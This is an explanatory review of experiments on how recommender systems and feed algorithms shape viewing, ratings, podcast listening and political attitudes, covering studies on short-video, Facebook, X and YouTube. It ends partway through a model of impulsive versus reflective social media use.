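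Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition compares what a system recommends with what it would have learned to recommend if feeds had no effect on people. In a simulation, a researcher can produce that second system by deleting a line of code and retraining. On a working platform, nobody can switch off the feed's effect on its readers, so even full access to the company's code would not show whether the system meets the definition. The closest available substitute is a randomised experiment.

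## Experiments on what people choose to watch, hear and buy

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign in which 28 celebrities told viewers, in clips mostly under 30 seconds long, that it was late and time to sleep. The platform promoted the clips to a randomly chosen tenth of its users, and that group then spent more time on the app, especially in the middle of the night. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, argue that the campaign led the recommender system to detect a demand it had been missing. Because the platform assigned users at random, the campaign almost certainly caused the extra viewing, but it is harder to tell whether the taste behind that viewing already existed.

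### The sleep-reminder experiment

Between 1 and 5 a.m., the ranking software added a fixed bonus to the clips' scores for users in the treatment group. The bonus ended once a clip had appeared in a user's feed, so each user got at most one boosted clip. The platform shows the average user about 400 videos a day. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from the treatment group with 100,000 from the control group during the campaign week and for eight weeks afterwards. In the campaign week, 18.5% of the treatment group received a reminder, against 2.3% of the control group. The treatment group's late-night use was 14.75% higher than the control group's, and its total use was 2.18% higher.

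The effect shrank after the bonus ended but did not disappear. The table shows the difference between the groups in weekly totals, so its first row differs slightly from the daily figures above.

| Week | Total use | Use between 1 and 5 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | +2.1% | +13.8% |
| 1 week after | +0.9% | +6.9% |
| 4 weeks after | +0.9% | +5.0% |
| 6 weeks after | +0.9% | +4.8% |
| 8 weeks after | No clear difference | +3.6% |

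Most of the treatment group never received a clip, so the effect on those who did must have been larger than these averages. Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use rose by 93% in the campaign week among people who received a reminder because of the bonus. This is a surprisingly large effect for one short clip and needs replication. People who had not used the app at night in the week before the campaign may have reacted differently. Their late-night use was about 2% lower in the treatment group than in the control group, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance.

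The make-up of the feed changed too. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, games' share of recommendations was 3.9% larger in the treatment group than in the control group, and anime's was 2.5% larger. The shares for books and cars were 2.4% and 1.8% smaller. These are relative changes to small shares. Games, for instance, went from 3.92% of the feed to about 4.07%. Categories that had often appeared in celebrity fans' feeds before the experiment generally gained more.

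Luo and colleagues attribute these results to "forced exploration". Before the campaign, the system's estimates of some users' interest in celebrity content were too low, so it rarely showed them any and collected few responses that could have corrected the estimates. The bonus put a celebrity clip in front of these users, they responded, and the system raised its estimates. The extra viewing continued after the bonus ended because the estimates stayed higher.

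Their mathematical model measures how well the feed suits a group of users as

$$A = 1 - (\theta - \lambda)^2$$

where $\theta$ is the group's taste for a type of content and $\lambda$ is how much of it the feed supplies. If $\theta$ is 0.9 and the system supplies 0.5, the match is 0.84. If the system learns from the campaign and raises its supply to 0.85, the match is 0.9975, and people watch more. Changing the policy has a cost in the model, so the system ignores small hints that it is wrong. A temporary boost can produce a hint large enough to act on.

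### Could the data tell discovery from creation?

The model holds users' tastes, $\theta$, fixed, so viewing can rise only because supply has moved closer to those tastes. Since the model cannot represent a change in taste, we need data to determine whether users had a latent demand for this content.

The changed feed fits both readings. If the campaign had given people a new taste for light entertainment, they would have clicked on more of it and the recommender would have supplied more, producing the same shift towards categories popular with celebrity fans. The small gain in celebrity entertainment itself is also odd on the discovery reading. Its share of the feed was only 0.6% larger over the eight weeks, or about a hundredth of a percentage point, while the share of games grew more than six times as much in relative terms.

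A better test is the proportion of recommended videos that people played. This rose in almost every category, so extra supply cannot be the whole explanation. Luo and colleagues reason that if the clips had worked like advertisements for celebrity content, the proportion should have risen most in categories close to it. They found no clear relationship between closeness and the size of the rise, and concluded that the system had become better at choosing videos within each category. The missing relationship is evidence against a newly created taste for celebrities in particular. But the proportion would also rise everywhere if people had become more willing to keep watching in general. Luo and colleagues concede that they cannot rule this out, though they note that time spent on live streams, which the short-video recommender does not control, did not change.

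A change of routine is another possibility. Someone who stays up late for a week may keep doing so, and the feed may show different videos at night than during the day because the platform's ranking takes the time of day into account. The comparison of categories pools each user's videos over the whole day, so more night-time viewing could shift the mix a little without any change in the user's tastes or the system's estimate of them. Luo and colleagues argue that habit would only repeat old viewing patterns, but that argument applies to habits about content, not bedtime.

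Discovery should depend on how much evidence the system already had about a user's interests. Luo and colleagues therefore divided people into fifths by how much celebrity content their feeds had contained before the campaign. They expected the system to learn most about the middle groups, for whom it had some evidence of interest but not much. During the campaign week, the share of celebrity content barely changed for the fifth who had seen the most (−0.05%). It rose by 1.13% in the second-highest fifth, 1.71% in the middle fifth and 0.62% in each of the lowest two. This pattern matches the prediction, but none of the differences from the top fifth is statistically significant, even though the tests treat each user's days as separate observations, which tends to make results look more certain than they are.

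The experiment shows that a tiny, brief change to a feed can be followed by weeks of altered recommendations and behaviour. Discovery is a reasonable explanation, and perhaps the most likely one, since a single clip seems unlikely to give somebody a new taste. But the data do not rule out other explanations.

### False predictions and the price of a song

Many sites display a predicted rating, such as "we think you would give this four stars". In three laboratory experiments reported in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues showed people predictions that were invented or distorted, to rule out discovery as an explanation. The figures are in an earlier version, published in the workshop proceedings *DecisionsRecSys11 Proceedings*.

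In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it from 1 to 5. Some first read that a recommender system predicted they would give it 1.5, and others read that it predicted 4.5. A control group saw no prediction and gave the episode 3.22 on average.

| When and how people saw the prediction | Average rating after "1.5" | Average rating after "4.5" |
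|---|---|---|
| Before watching | 2.78 | 3.48 |
| After watching | 2.88 | 3.43 |
| Before watching, from a system still "in its early stages" | 2.83 | 3.08 |

The second row matters most for the question of taste. A number shown after the episode cannot have changed how much people enjoyed watching it, yet it moved their ratings about as much as one shown beforehand. The researchers concluded that the number probably influences people while they are deciding on a rating. The third row suggests that people also treat the prediction as evidence, because the gap between the two groups was no longer statistically significant when people had reason to doubt the system.

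The other two experiments took predictions from a real recommender and distorted them. In one, 197 people watched television shows that were new to them. Those who saw a prediction 1.5 points too high gave ratings about half a point higher than those who saw one 1.5 points too low. In the other, 61 people rated jokes, and each point of distortion moved their ratings by an average of 0.35 points in the same direction.

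This can mislead the system as well. Suppose it predicts 4.5 for a joke that somebody would otherwise have rated 3. If the prediction shifts her rating by the average amount, she will give the joke about 3.5, so the system's error will appear to be one point when it was really one and a half. The system will also record the half-point shift as part of her taste. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* describes such ratings as contaminating the data that recommenders learn from. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues found that graphical displays distorted ratings less than numerical ones, but no design removed the effect.

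Rating a song involves no money, so the same group also studied what people would pay. In *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers’ Willingness to Pay*, randomly assigned recommendations changed how much participants were willing to spend on digital songs, even after the researchers had allowed for their existing preferences. According to the Carlson School's page on one of the researchers, *Shawn Curley*, each additional star raised the amount by 10 to 15%. The stars were unrelated to the listener's tastes, but she may simply have believed that a five-star song was more likely to suit her. That would be a false belief about the song, which she could correct by listening to it a few times.

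### Films and podcasts on working services

Beliefs also mattered in *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022), a field experiment by Guy Aridor and colleagues on MovieLens, a film recommendation site. They randomised which films the site recommended so that they could isolate the effect of a recommendation on whether people watched a film. They also collected data on what users believed about films. They concluded that recommendations work largely by giving people information, an effect that several popular models of recommender systems leave out.

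People also tended to have similar expectations of similar films, and the researchers found suggestive evidence that information about one film affected what people expected of others. A recommendation for one Korean thriller could therefore lead somebody to watch three more without any change in her taste in films. This is close to the theory in which consumers have fixed tastes that they learn gradually. It may apply less to short videos, because viewers have to decide in advance whether to spend two hours on a film, whereas a clip starts playing by itself and they can judge it within seconds.

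Another field experiment took place at Spotify, which wanted its music listeners to try podcasts. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) analysed 852,937 subscribers in 17 countries who had never streamed or followed a podcast on Spotify. For two weeks in 2019, these subscribers all had a row of ten suggestions, "Podcasts to Try", near the top of the app's home screen. For the treatment group, a neural network chose the ten podcasts based mainly on each person's music history. The control group's row contained the podcasts most popular with people of the same age group, gender and country.

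The personalised row increased podcast streams by 28.9%, from about 8 per hundred users to about 10. These numbers were small because most people in both groups ignored podcasts altogether. The gain came from more people trying a podcast. Those who would have listened with either row streamed slightly less with the personalised one. Since the two rows differed mainly in how well they fitted the individual, the personalised row seems to have helped people find podcasts that suited their existing tastes more than it created new ones. The network could predict podcast choices from the music people played, so some of the interest must have existed before anyone saw the row.

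Personalisation also narrowed what each listener heard. Holtz and colleagues measured variety with Shannon entropy,

$$H = -\sum_c s_c \ln s_c$$

where $s_c$ is the share of a person's listening that falls in category $c$. Somebody who divides her time equally between comedy and true crime scores 0.69. If she moves to 90% comedy she scores 0.33, and if she listens to nothing else she scores 0. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.5% lower in the treatment group. Part of that gap could reflect the different people whom the personalised row had drawn in. But the researchers also estimated a fall among those who would have listened either way. Meanwhile, listeners became more different from one another, by 6% on a separate measure.

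The experiment by Holtz and colleagues altered only the home screen, but the treatment group also streamed 10.5% more podcasts from other parts of the app, such as search and the personal library, and its listening there was 3.3% less varied. They saw this as a possible sign that preferences had changed. But the row of suggestions disappeared as soon as somebody streamed or followed a podcast, so a person who liked the first episode of a series may well have gone to her library for the second. That would count as listening outside the home screen even if she had only found a series she enjoyed and her preferences hadn't changed.

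Experiments on other services have had mixed results. Holtz and colleagues cite one by Claussen, Peukert and Sen on a news website, where personalisation also narrowed what people read, including in sections that the site had not personalised. They also cite one by Lee and Hosanagar, in which recommendations left the variety of individual customers' choices unchanged or increased it, but made customers as a whole more alike. These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because one group of researchers measured variety by categories and the other by sales of individual products.

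### Users who click with the algorithm in mind

All these studies of working services treat a click or a play as a response to the item on the screen. Users who know that the system learns from them may also click to influence what they see later. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, cite interview studies and a recent large-scale experiment indicating that people use likes and comments to shape their own feeds. In one of their examples, a person who enjoys a niche type of video engages with it more than she feels like at the time so that the system will keep showing it to her.

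A user of this kind clicks when

$$u + v > 0$$

where $u$ is what she expects to get from the item now and $v$ is the value she places on its effect on her later feed. Suppose a baker would enjoy a clip of a collapsing wedding cake, worth 3 points to her. She expects that watching it will bring ten more such clips, each of which would annoy her by half a point. The total is −2, so she scrolls past. Next comes a dull sourdough tutorial worth −1, but she expects a like to bring five good recipes worth 1 point each. The total is 4, so she likes it. Her record now suggests that she prefers the tutorial to the collapsing cake, which is the opposite of how much she would have enjoyed them.

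The same record might be a fairly good guide to what she wants her feed to contain. A strategic click resembles a vote on the feed, and it may reflect a more considered judgement than an impulsive click does. But the log doesn't distinguish strategic clicks from impulsive ones, and the strategic ones depend on her theory of the algorithm, which may be wrong. If a platform announces that replies will count for more, people may reply more the next day although nobody's tastes have changed. Ashton and Franklin also note that a system may have taught users to behave in ways that raise its score, which is different both from learning about them and from changing what they want.

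Some people click on things to benefit strangers. In a survey of 100 users by Fedorova and colleagues, 32 said they had engaged with something, or avoided engaging with it, to influence other people's feeds. The sample is small, but people also organise to do this, as in campaigns by readers on TikTok to promote books by marginalised authors.

Fedorova and colleagues model how such a campaign could succeed. Their recommender has limited data and keeps only the strongest patterns in people's ratings. If a minority's taste for niche books is too weak a pattern to keep, the system recommends bestsellers to everyone. Suppose some mainstream readers then overstate their interest in one niche book. If they overstate it enough, the system keeps the pattern and the minority starts to receive recommendations it likes. If they overstate it too much, the system treats them as members of the minority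 and their own recommendations get worse. Between these two levels, some people's recommendations improve and nobody's get worse. A platform that values engagement also gains, because the campaigners are more active than they would otherwise have been.

Using reading records from the book site Goodreads, the researchers also simulated a campaign in which 80% of the readers who mainly liked bestsellers supported ten niche books. Recommendations to the niche readers improved considerably, and overall accuracy hardly changed. False evidence about what some people want can therefore help a system serve others better, so better recommendations do not prove that the system has correctly inferred what each user wants.

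Strategic clicking probably doesn't explain the sleep-reminder result, because the platform did not tell the two groups different things about its algorithm. Researchers testing for a change of taste should still account for it, because participants may choose strategically if they think their choices in the test will alter their feeds.

### Choices made months later, outside the app

None of these experiments had both groups choose from the same options outside the service some months after the treatment. Luo and colleagues followed people for eight weeks, but inside an app whose feed had changed in the meantime. Holtz and colleagues say they could not measure the effects of long-term exposure to personalised recommendations. The participants who watched sitcoms gave their ratings soon after the episode ended.

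In the missing test for the sleep-reminder campaign, researchers could invite people from both groups to another website six months later. They would offer everyone the same set of clips on celebrities, games, books and cars, and explain that their choices won't be shared with the platform. If the treatment group still chooses more entertainment, something about the people has changed, and asking what they expect from each clip would help to separate beliefs from tastes. If the two groups choose alike, the lasting difference was probably in the feed or in people's routines.

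It would also help to have asked users before the campaign how much they would enjoy celebrity clips. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) reports that people predict their own ratings better than recommender systems do. If the extra viewing came mostly from people who had expected to enjoy the clips, the system was learning a preference its users already knew they had. If it came from people who had expected to be bored, they either discovered a taste they already had or acquired a new one. Repeating the campaign with randomly chosen subjects, such as chess, would help to separate those two possibilities.

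Such a study would have to be large. Only about 16 in every 100 people in the treatment group received a clip because of the bonus. If the clip shifted their tastes by a fifth of a standard deviation, the average difference between the groups would be about 0.03 standard deviations. By the usual rules for sample size, detecting that difference would take roughly 15,000 people in each group, compared with about 400 if everyone in the treatment group and nobody in the control group had seen a clip. Inviting only people who already used the app at night before the campaign would reduce the number needed, since they were the most likely to receive a reminder.

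## Experiments that switch or reorder political feeds

Political opinions are easier to test outside an app than tastes in video, because researchers can ask everyone the same survey questions, whatever their feeds have shown them. Several teams have run such surveys with thousands of people, and their results seem to conflict. In 2020, moving Facebook and Instagram users off the algorithmic feed for three months had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. In 2023, moving X users onto the algorithmic feed for seven weeks made their opinions more conservative. Part of the conflict may be because one experiment turned the algorithmic feed off and the other turned it on, but they also differed in platform, year and survey questions.

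### Three months off the algorithm

During the 2020 US election, Meta and outside academics ran a set of experiments on consenting users. In the simplest, described in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced the default feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content. According to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views*, hateful and intolerant content fell by almost half, while untrustworthy content increased because Meta's algorithm normally pushes down sources that repeatedly share misinformation.

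None of this detectably changed what people knew about politics, how far apart they were on the issues, or affective polarisation, the hostility that supporters of one party feel towards the other. A companion experiment removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds for three months. Princeton SPIA (2023) reports that participants saw far less political news, but the researchers again detected no effect on beliefs or opinions.

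Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tried to weaken echo chambers by ranking posts lower if they came from friends, Pages and groups that shared a user's political leaning. They did this for about half of 23,377 users from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Such posts made up 36.2% of what the treatment group saw and 53.7% of what the control group saw. Sources that leaned neither way filled more of the freed space than sources on the other side did. The treatment group also became more likely to react to the like-minded posts that remained.

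The researchers detected no change in eight measures of political attitudes, including affective polarisation and ideological extremity. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 on any of them. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. The research team included Meta employees, but the lead academics controlled the analysis and the text, none of the academics took payment from Meta, and the company could not block publication.

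These results are precise, but the treatment changed people's political reading only modestly. It reduced the number of like-minded posts in a typical day from 143 to 92. Politics made up 6.9% of the median Facebook user's feed, and at that share only three or four of the 51 removed posts would have been political. The true number was probably a little higher, because participants saw more like-minded political content than other users did. Nyhan and colleagues give the small amount of politics on Facebook as one possible reason for their result. They also warn that adding like-minded posts might polarise people more than removing them depolarises people, and that their design could not capture the effects of years of earlier use.

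### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching from an algorithmic feed to a chronological one and the reverse. In 2023, X let users choose between the algorithmic "For You" feed and the chronological "Following" feed, so the researchers needed no help from the company. They recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer. At the start, 76% of participants were using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% the chronological one. The assignment therefore produced four groups, two that switched feeds and two that stayed on the feed they already used. The final survey reached 4,965 people.

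| | Chronological throughout | Switched to algorithmic | Algorithmic throughout | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican priorities, score out of 100 | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Found investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Did not view Zelensky positively | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
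| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |

Switching the algorithm on moved people's priorities 4.7 points towards issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. The score appears to move in steps of a third of the scale. If so, the shift is equivalent to about one person in seven swapping one priority for a Republican one. All the differences between the first two columns are statistically significant, but the estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for priorities runs from 0.7 to 8.7 points, and the one for views of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, from 1.8 to 13.0. On an index combining all the questions about policy and current news, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21).

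Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these outcomes. The combined index moved 0.02 standard deviations in the conservative direction. This comparison included 3,759 people, about three times the 1,206 who started on the chronological feed, so the researchers would very probably have detected a leftward shift of 0.12 standard deviations.

Neither switch changed a combined measure of party loyalty and affective polarisation, which fits the Meta results. But the shift in attitudes came mainly from Republicans and independents, and the combined measure covers only 1,059 of the 2,659 people in that group, so it provides little evidence about them.

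Policy priorities are the outcome in the table closest to a want, since they concern what people would like the government to work on. But the survey didn't separate changes in what people want from changes in what they believe. Someone may rank crime higher only because she has come to believe from her feed that crime is rising.

### Accounts that people go on following

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off to the accounts people follow while it is on. X's algorithmic feed showed people more posts by conservatives and political activists than the chronological feed did, and some people began to follow the accounts they saw there. Posts from followed accounts also appear in the chronological feed, so people who turn the algorithm off still see much of what it led them to.

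To test this, the researchers used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts in each participant's two feeds, including the one they had not been assigned. After seven weeks, the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9.0 percentage points higher for people who had switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed than for people who had stayed on the chronological feed. The two groups had not differed in this way before the experiment. People who switched from the algorithmic to the chronological feed did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed.

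The table fits this account well. On opinions, the three groups that had recently used the algorithm look similar, and the group that stayed on the chronological feed differs from them. But only the comparisons within each starting group are randomised. The people who started on the chronological feed had actively chosen it, and they were older, more educated and more interested in hard news than the rest. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics. They acknowledge that they could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, which might affect both the choice of feed and the response to a new one.

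Another difficulty is that many of the people on the chronological feed had probably used the algorithmic feed before. Twitter introduced it in 2016, and by 2023 users had to opt out of it. If its effects lasted indefinitely, these people should already have shown them, and seven more weeks should have made less difference. Perhaps the earlier effects had faded, or the feed had changed since Elon Musk bought the company in 2022. The experiment can't settle this, because no participants switched the algorithm on and then off again.

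The finding also depends on two groups of about 600 people, and the researchers asked about priorities, Trump and Ukraine only at the end. They therefore couldn't check directly whether the group that switched was already slightly more conservative on these topics, although the groups matched on party and the other characteristics measured beforehand. Imperfect compliance is less of a worry, because it would normally make an effect look smaller. About 85% of participants also said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time, and the extension confirmed the setting for 89% of those who ran it. Slightly more of those who had to switch feeds dropped out (22.7%, against 20.9% of the others), but the results held up when the researchers allowed for selective dropout.

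Outside researchers who commented in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) considered the experiment rigorous. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, thought it complemented the Meta studies. In his view, X's feed promotes whatever engages people, which in the US in 2023 was more conservative content. He thought engagement optimisation elsewhere could therefore push opinion in another direction. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, thought the idea of lasting effects was probably the study's most important contribution.

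That idea could explain why Guess and colleagues found no effect, since a chronological feed on Facebook or Instagram still draws on connections that the algorithm may have encouraged. It explains the result of Nyhan and colleagues less well, because they reduced posts from like-minded friends, Pages and groups, including those participants had chosen to follow. This removed some of the material that is supposed to keep opinions in place. Either the reduction was too small to matter, or opinions that people have held for years can last without regular exposure to supporting posts.

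Gauthier and colleagues point to experiments in which people left a platform and so also lost the accounts they followed. Deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced polarisation. Deactivation during the 2020 election reduced self-reported votes for Trump relative to his opponent, but that result did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

### Meta's emergency changes

The 2020 results may have another explanation. Around the election, Meta made emergency changes to its platforms, known as "break glass" measures, to slow the spread of viral content and moderate inflammatory posts more strictly. Tech Policy Press' *We know a little about Meta's break glass measures* describes a letter to the journal *Science* complaining that the public does not know when most of the 63 changes to the news feed took place or what they did. If the measures made the algorithmic feed calmer than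 usual, Guess and colleagues, who compared it with a chronological feed, may have missed effects that the ordinary algorithm would have had.

*Science*, which had published the study, printed the letter alongside an editorial by its own editors, *Context matters in social media* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024). According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, the editors thought the emergency measures might have influenced the paper's conclusions and wanted to attach a more prominent caveat.

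The dispute was partly about how Meta had used the findings. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), Meta stressed that the experimental changes had not reduced polarisation and that the outside researchers had "full operational and intellectual independence". Hendrix and Barrett criticised Meta's presentation of the studies in *The politics of social media research* (2024). The letter was about what Meta had done to the feed during the study, so the researchers' independence doesn't answer it.

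Still, Guess and colleagues would probably have found little effect on attitudes even without the emergency measures, though this can't be tested. Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect from switching off the algorithm on a different platform, X, in a summer without a presidential election. X may have changed its algorithm during those seven weeks without telling anyone, but there is no sign that it was trying to calm its users.

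In *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*, Munger considers the partnership the best work of its kind but argues that platforms change too quickly for anyone to replicate such studies, so even very precise estimates may not apply elsewhere. He would rather have regulators require platforms to measure and disclose their own effects.

### Moving only the hostile posts

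Switching from one feed to another changes many things at once, so it can't identify which posts affect people. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) makes a related complaint, that studies of broad average effects often give engineers and regulators little to act on. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, left X's algorithm running and moved only one kind of post. (*Science* published the work in 2025.)

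The researchers' browser extension intercepted the "For You" feed and sent it to a language model, which checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for partisan violence. The software flagged posts with at least four of the eight. For some participants it pushed flagged posts far down the feed, and for others it inserted extra ones that matched their political side. Each group had a separate control group with an unaltered feed. The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with the first three as a baseline, and 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed it. Without such methods, researchers usually need a platform's cooperation and rarely get it, according to CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025).

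The day after the experiment, participants rated the opposing party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who had seen fewer flagged posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. Both intervals come close to zero (0.15 to 4.06 and −4.79 to −0.17). Questions placed inside the feed gave similar results. Anger, also measured in the feed, fell by about five points out of 100 with fewer hostile posts and rose by about five with more, but the changes in emotion were no longer detectable in the survey afterwards.

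The two effects were about the same size, although exposure to flagged posts fell by 91% in the first group and rose by only 23% in the second. If each post had a constant effect, the second group should have moved about a quarter as far as the first. The intervals are wide enough that the match could be chance. The extra posts, which the software took from other participants' feeds, may also have been more striking than the ones people usually saw.

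Piccardi and colleagues compare their effect with about three years of rising hostility between American parties. Quattrociocchi, commenting for Science Media Centre Spain, also found the comparison useful. The long-term rise lasted, but the experiment measured people one day after it ended, so we don't know whether the effect would grow, stay the same or wear off if a platform kept reducing such posts.

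It is also unclear how much engagement a platform would lose by making this change. The researchers found no statistically significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts, and suggest that any effect on engagement would be small. Yet the reposting rate was 38% lower in the group that saw fewer hostile posts than in its control group (0.46% against 0.74%), and the liking rate was 16% lower. These differences may be noise, but the study was too small to rule out a drop that would matter to a platform.

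Hostility changed in this experiment but not in the seven-week experiment on the same platform, possibly because Piccardi and colleagues targeted the posts most likely to cause it and recruited only people who identified with a party and had at least some politics in their feeds. X's own algorithm changes the whole mix of posts, including the amount of entertainment, and some of those changes may offset one another. The two results are compatible if hostile posts make people more hostile but the choice between X's two feeds has little overall effect on hostility.

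### Twenty-three minutes of recommended videos

Critics of YouTube have long worried that its recommendations lead viewers towards extreme opinions. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested this on a copy of YouTube's interface they had built. They ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total, one on gun control and three on the minimum wage.

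In the first three, participants watched an opening video and then chose each next video from four recommendations, up to five videos in total. The recommendations came from YouTube's network, but the researchers altered the mix. In the balanced version, two of the four took the same side as the video just watched and two took the opposite side. In the slanted version, three took the same side. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average. A survey immediately after the session scored opinions on the issue from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

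Slanted recommendations changed what people watched but mostly did not change their opinions. The exceptions were two shifts in the conservative direction, of 0.03 and 0.05, both in one experiment on the minimum wage. The opening video had clearer effects on moderates than the recommendations did. In the fourth experiment, participants watched a fixed sequence of videos, and sequences that grew steadily more extreme had no more effect than those that didn't.

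The two recommendation systems led to only small differences in what people watched. With slanted rather than balanced recommendations, liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. Over four choices, that is about a quarter to half of one video. A recommender may realistically have only this much influence on people who are free to choose, but a difference of half a video is unlikely to change anyone's mind about gun control. The fourth experiment is a stronger test of persuasion because people could not avoid the more extreme material, though it was also brief.

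Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out effects from months or years of viewing, or effects on a small group of susceptible people. Unlike YouTube's, their recommendations also did not adapt to a person's viewing history. In response to the criticism that their sessions were short, they note that many published experiments have changed political attitudes with much shorter exposures. The median in the comparable studies they reviewed was 101 seconds.

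### Sizes on a common scale

Some of these papers report effects in standard deviations and others in points on a scale. The last column below converts points to standard deviations by assuming that opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale. This is a rough guess, but the true figure is unlikely to differ enough to change the overall conclusions.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Duration | Result | Standard deviations |
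|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Algorithm off, Facebook and Instagram | 3 months | No detectable change in attitudes | Near zero |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Fewer like-minded posts | 3 months | No measurable change in attitudes | Less than 0.12 |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm on, X | 7 weeks | More conservative on policy and news | 0.12 |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm off, X | 7 weeks | No significant change | 0.02 |
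| Piccardi and colleagues | Fewer hostile posts, X | 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer to other party | About 0.08 |
| Piccardi and colleagues | More hostile posts, X | 7 days | 2.5 degrees colder to other party | About 0.10 |
| Liu and colleagues | Slanted recommendations | 23 minutes | Mostly none, with shifts of 3 and 5 points in two comparisons | About 0.12 and 0.20 in those two |

The papers' conclusions differ more than their measured effects. Liu and colleagues describe effects as limited even though, on this scale, they are at least as large as the one Gauthier and colleagues present as evidence that algorithms can shape political opinion. Liu and colleagues' first three experiments could reliably detect shifts of 2 to 4 points, or about 0.08 to 0.16 standard deviations, so some of their comparisons could have missed an effect as large as the one found on X. Nyhan and colleagues could have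 detected an effect of that size, but most of their outcomes measure whether people moved further towards their own side. If a feed pushed everyone slightly to the right, conservatives would become more extreme and liberals less so, and the two changes would partly cancel. Nyhan and colleagues did check whether the effect differed between liberals and conservatives, and found no sign that it did.

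A shift of a tenth of a standard deviation would be hard to notice in one person but could matter in a close election if it moved many voters in the same direction and lasted until they voted. These experiments show that some changes to a feed can cause shifts of about this size within weeks. None of them followed people for long after their feeds returned to normal.

These experiments also changed the feeds of only a few thousand people and left everyone else's alone. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* notes that the experiment by Guess and colleagues therefore could not measure how ranking influences what people post. A politician who learns that insults reach more people may post more of them. People with chronological feeds would see the extra insults too, so comparing the two groups in an experiment would miss any effect those insults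 had on both groups' opinions.

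## Experiments and surveys on whether people want the time they spend

Platform logs don't show whether people who stay up watching videos want to or have trouble stopping. To find out, economists have let users restrict their own future use and asked what they would pay to have an app switched off. Many people use social media more than they would choose to in advance, and some would rather it did not exist. It is less clear how much feed ranking contributes to this.

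### One user with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The host concludes that the guest loves crisps and refills the bowl, but the guest was hoping somebody would move it out of reach. The same conclusion would probably have been right about a bowl of salad. The platform in their model also wants to make users happy, but it can observe only how long they stay. Kleinberg and colleagues leave out the profit motive to show that a platform can make this mistake without being greedy.

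In their model, a user has an impulsive self, who moves on to the next item whenever the current one is tempting, and a reflective self, who experiences the resulting gain or loss. Suppose the time each item takes is worth 1 to the user. On Feed X she views 4 items, each worth 3 to her, so she gains 4 × (3 − 1) = 8. On Feed Y she views 20 items, each worth 0.5, so she loses 20 × (1 − 0.5) = 10. A platform that judged the feeds by engagement would prefer Y because it holds her five times as long.

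To explain how a feed like Y could hold anyone, the model divides a session into two phases. In the first, the user is interested, and each item has an average value of $\bar v$. After each item there is a probability $q$ that she still wants more. Once her interest runs out, further items are worth nothing to her, but each one tempts her impulsive self to continue with probability $p$, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness". If the time each item takes is worth $W$, the expected length of a session and her expected net gain are

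$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

Feed Y could consist of four items worth 2.5 each, followed by sixteen that are worth nothing but are hard to stop watching.

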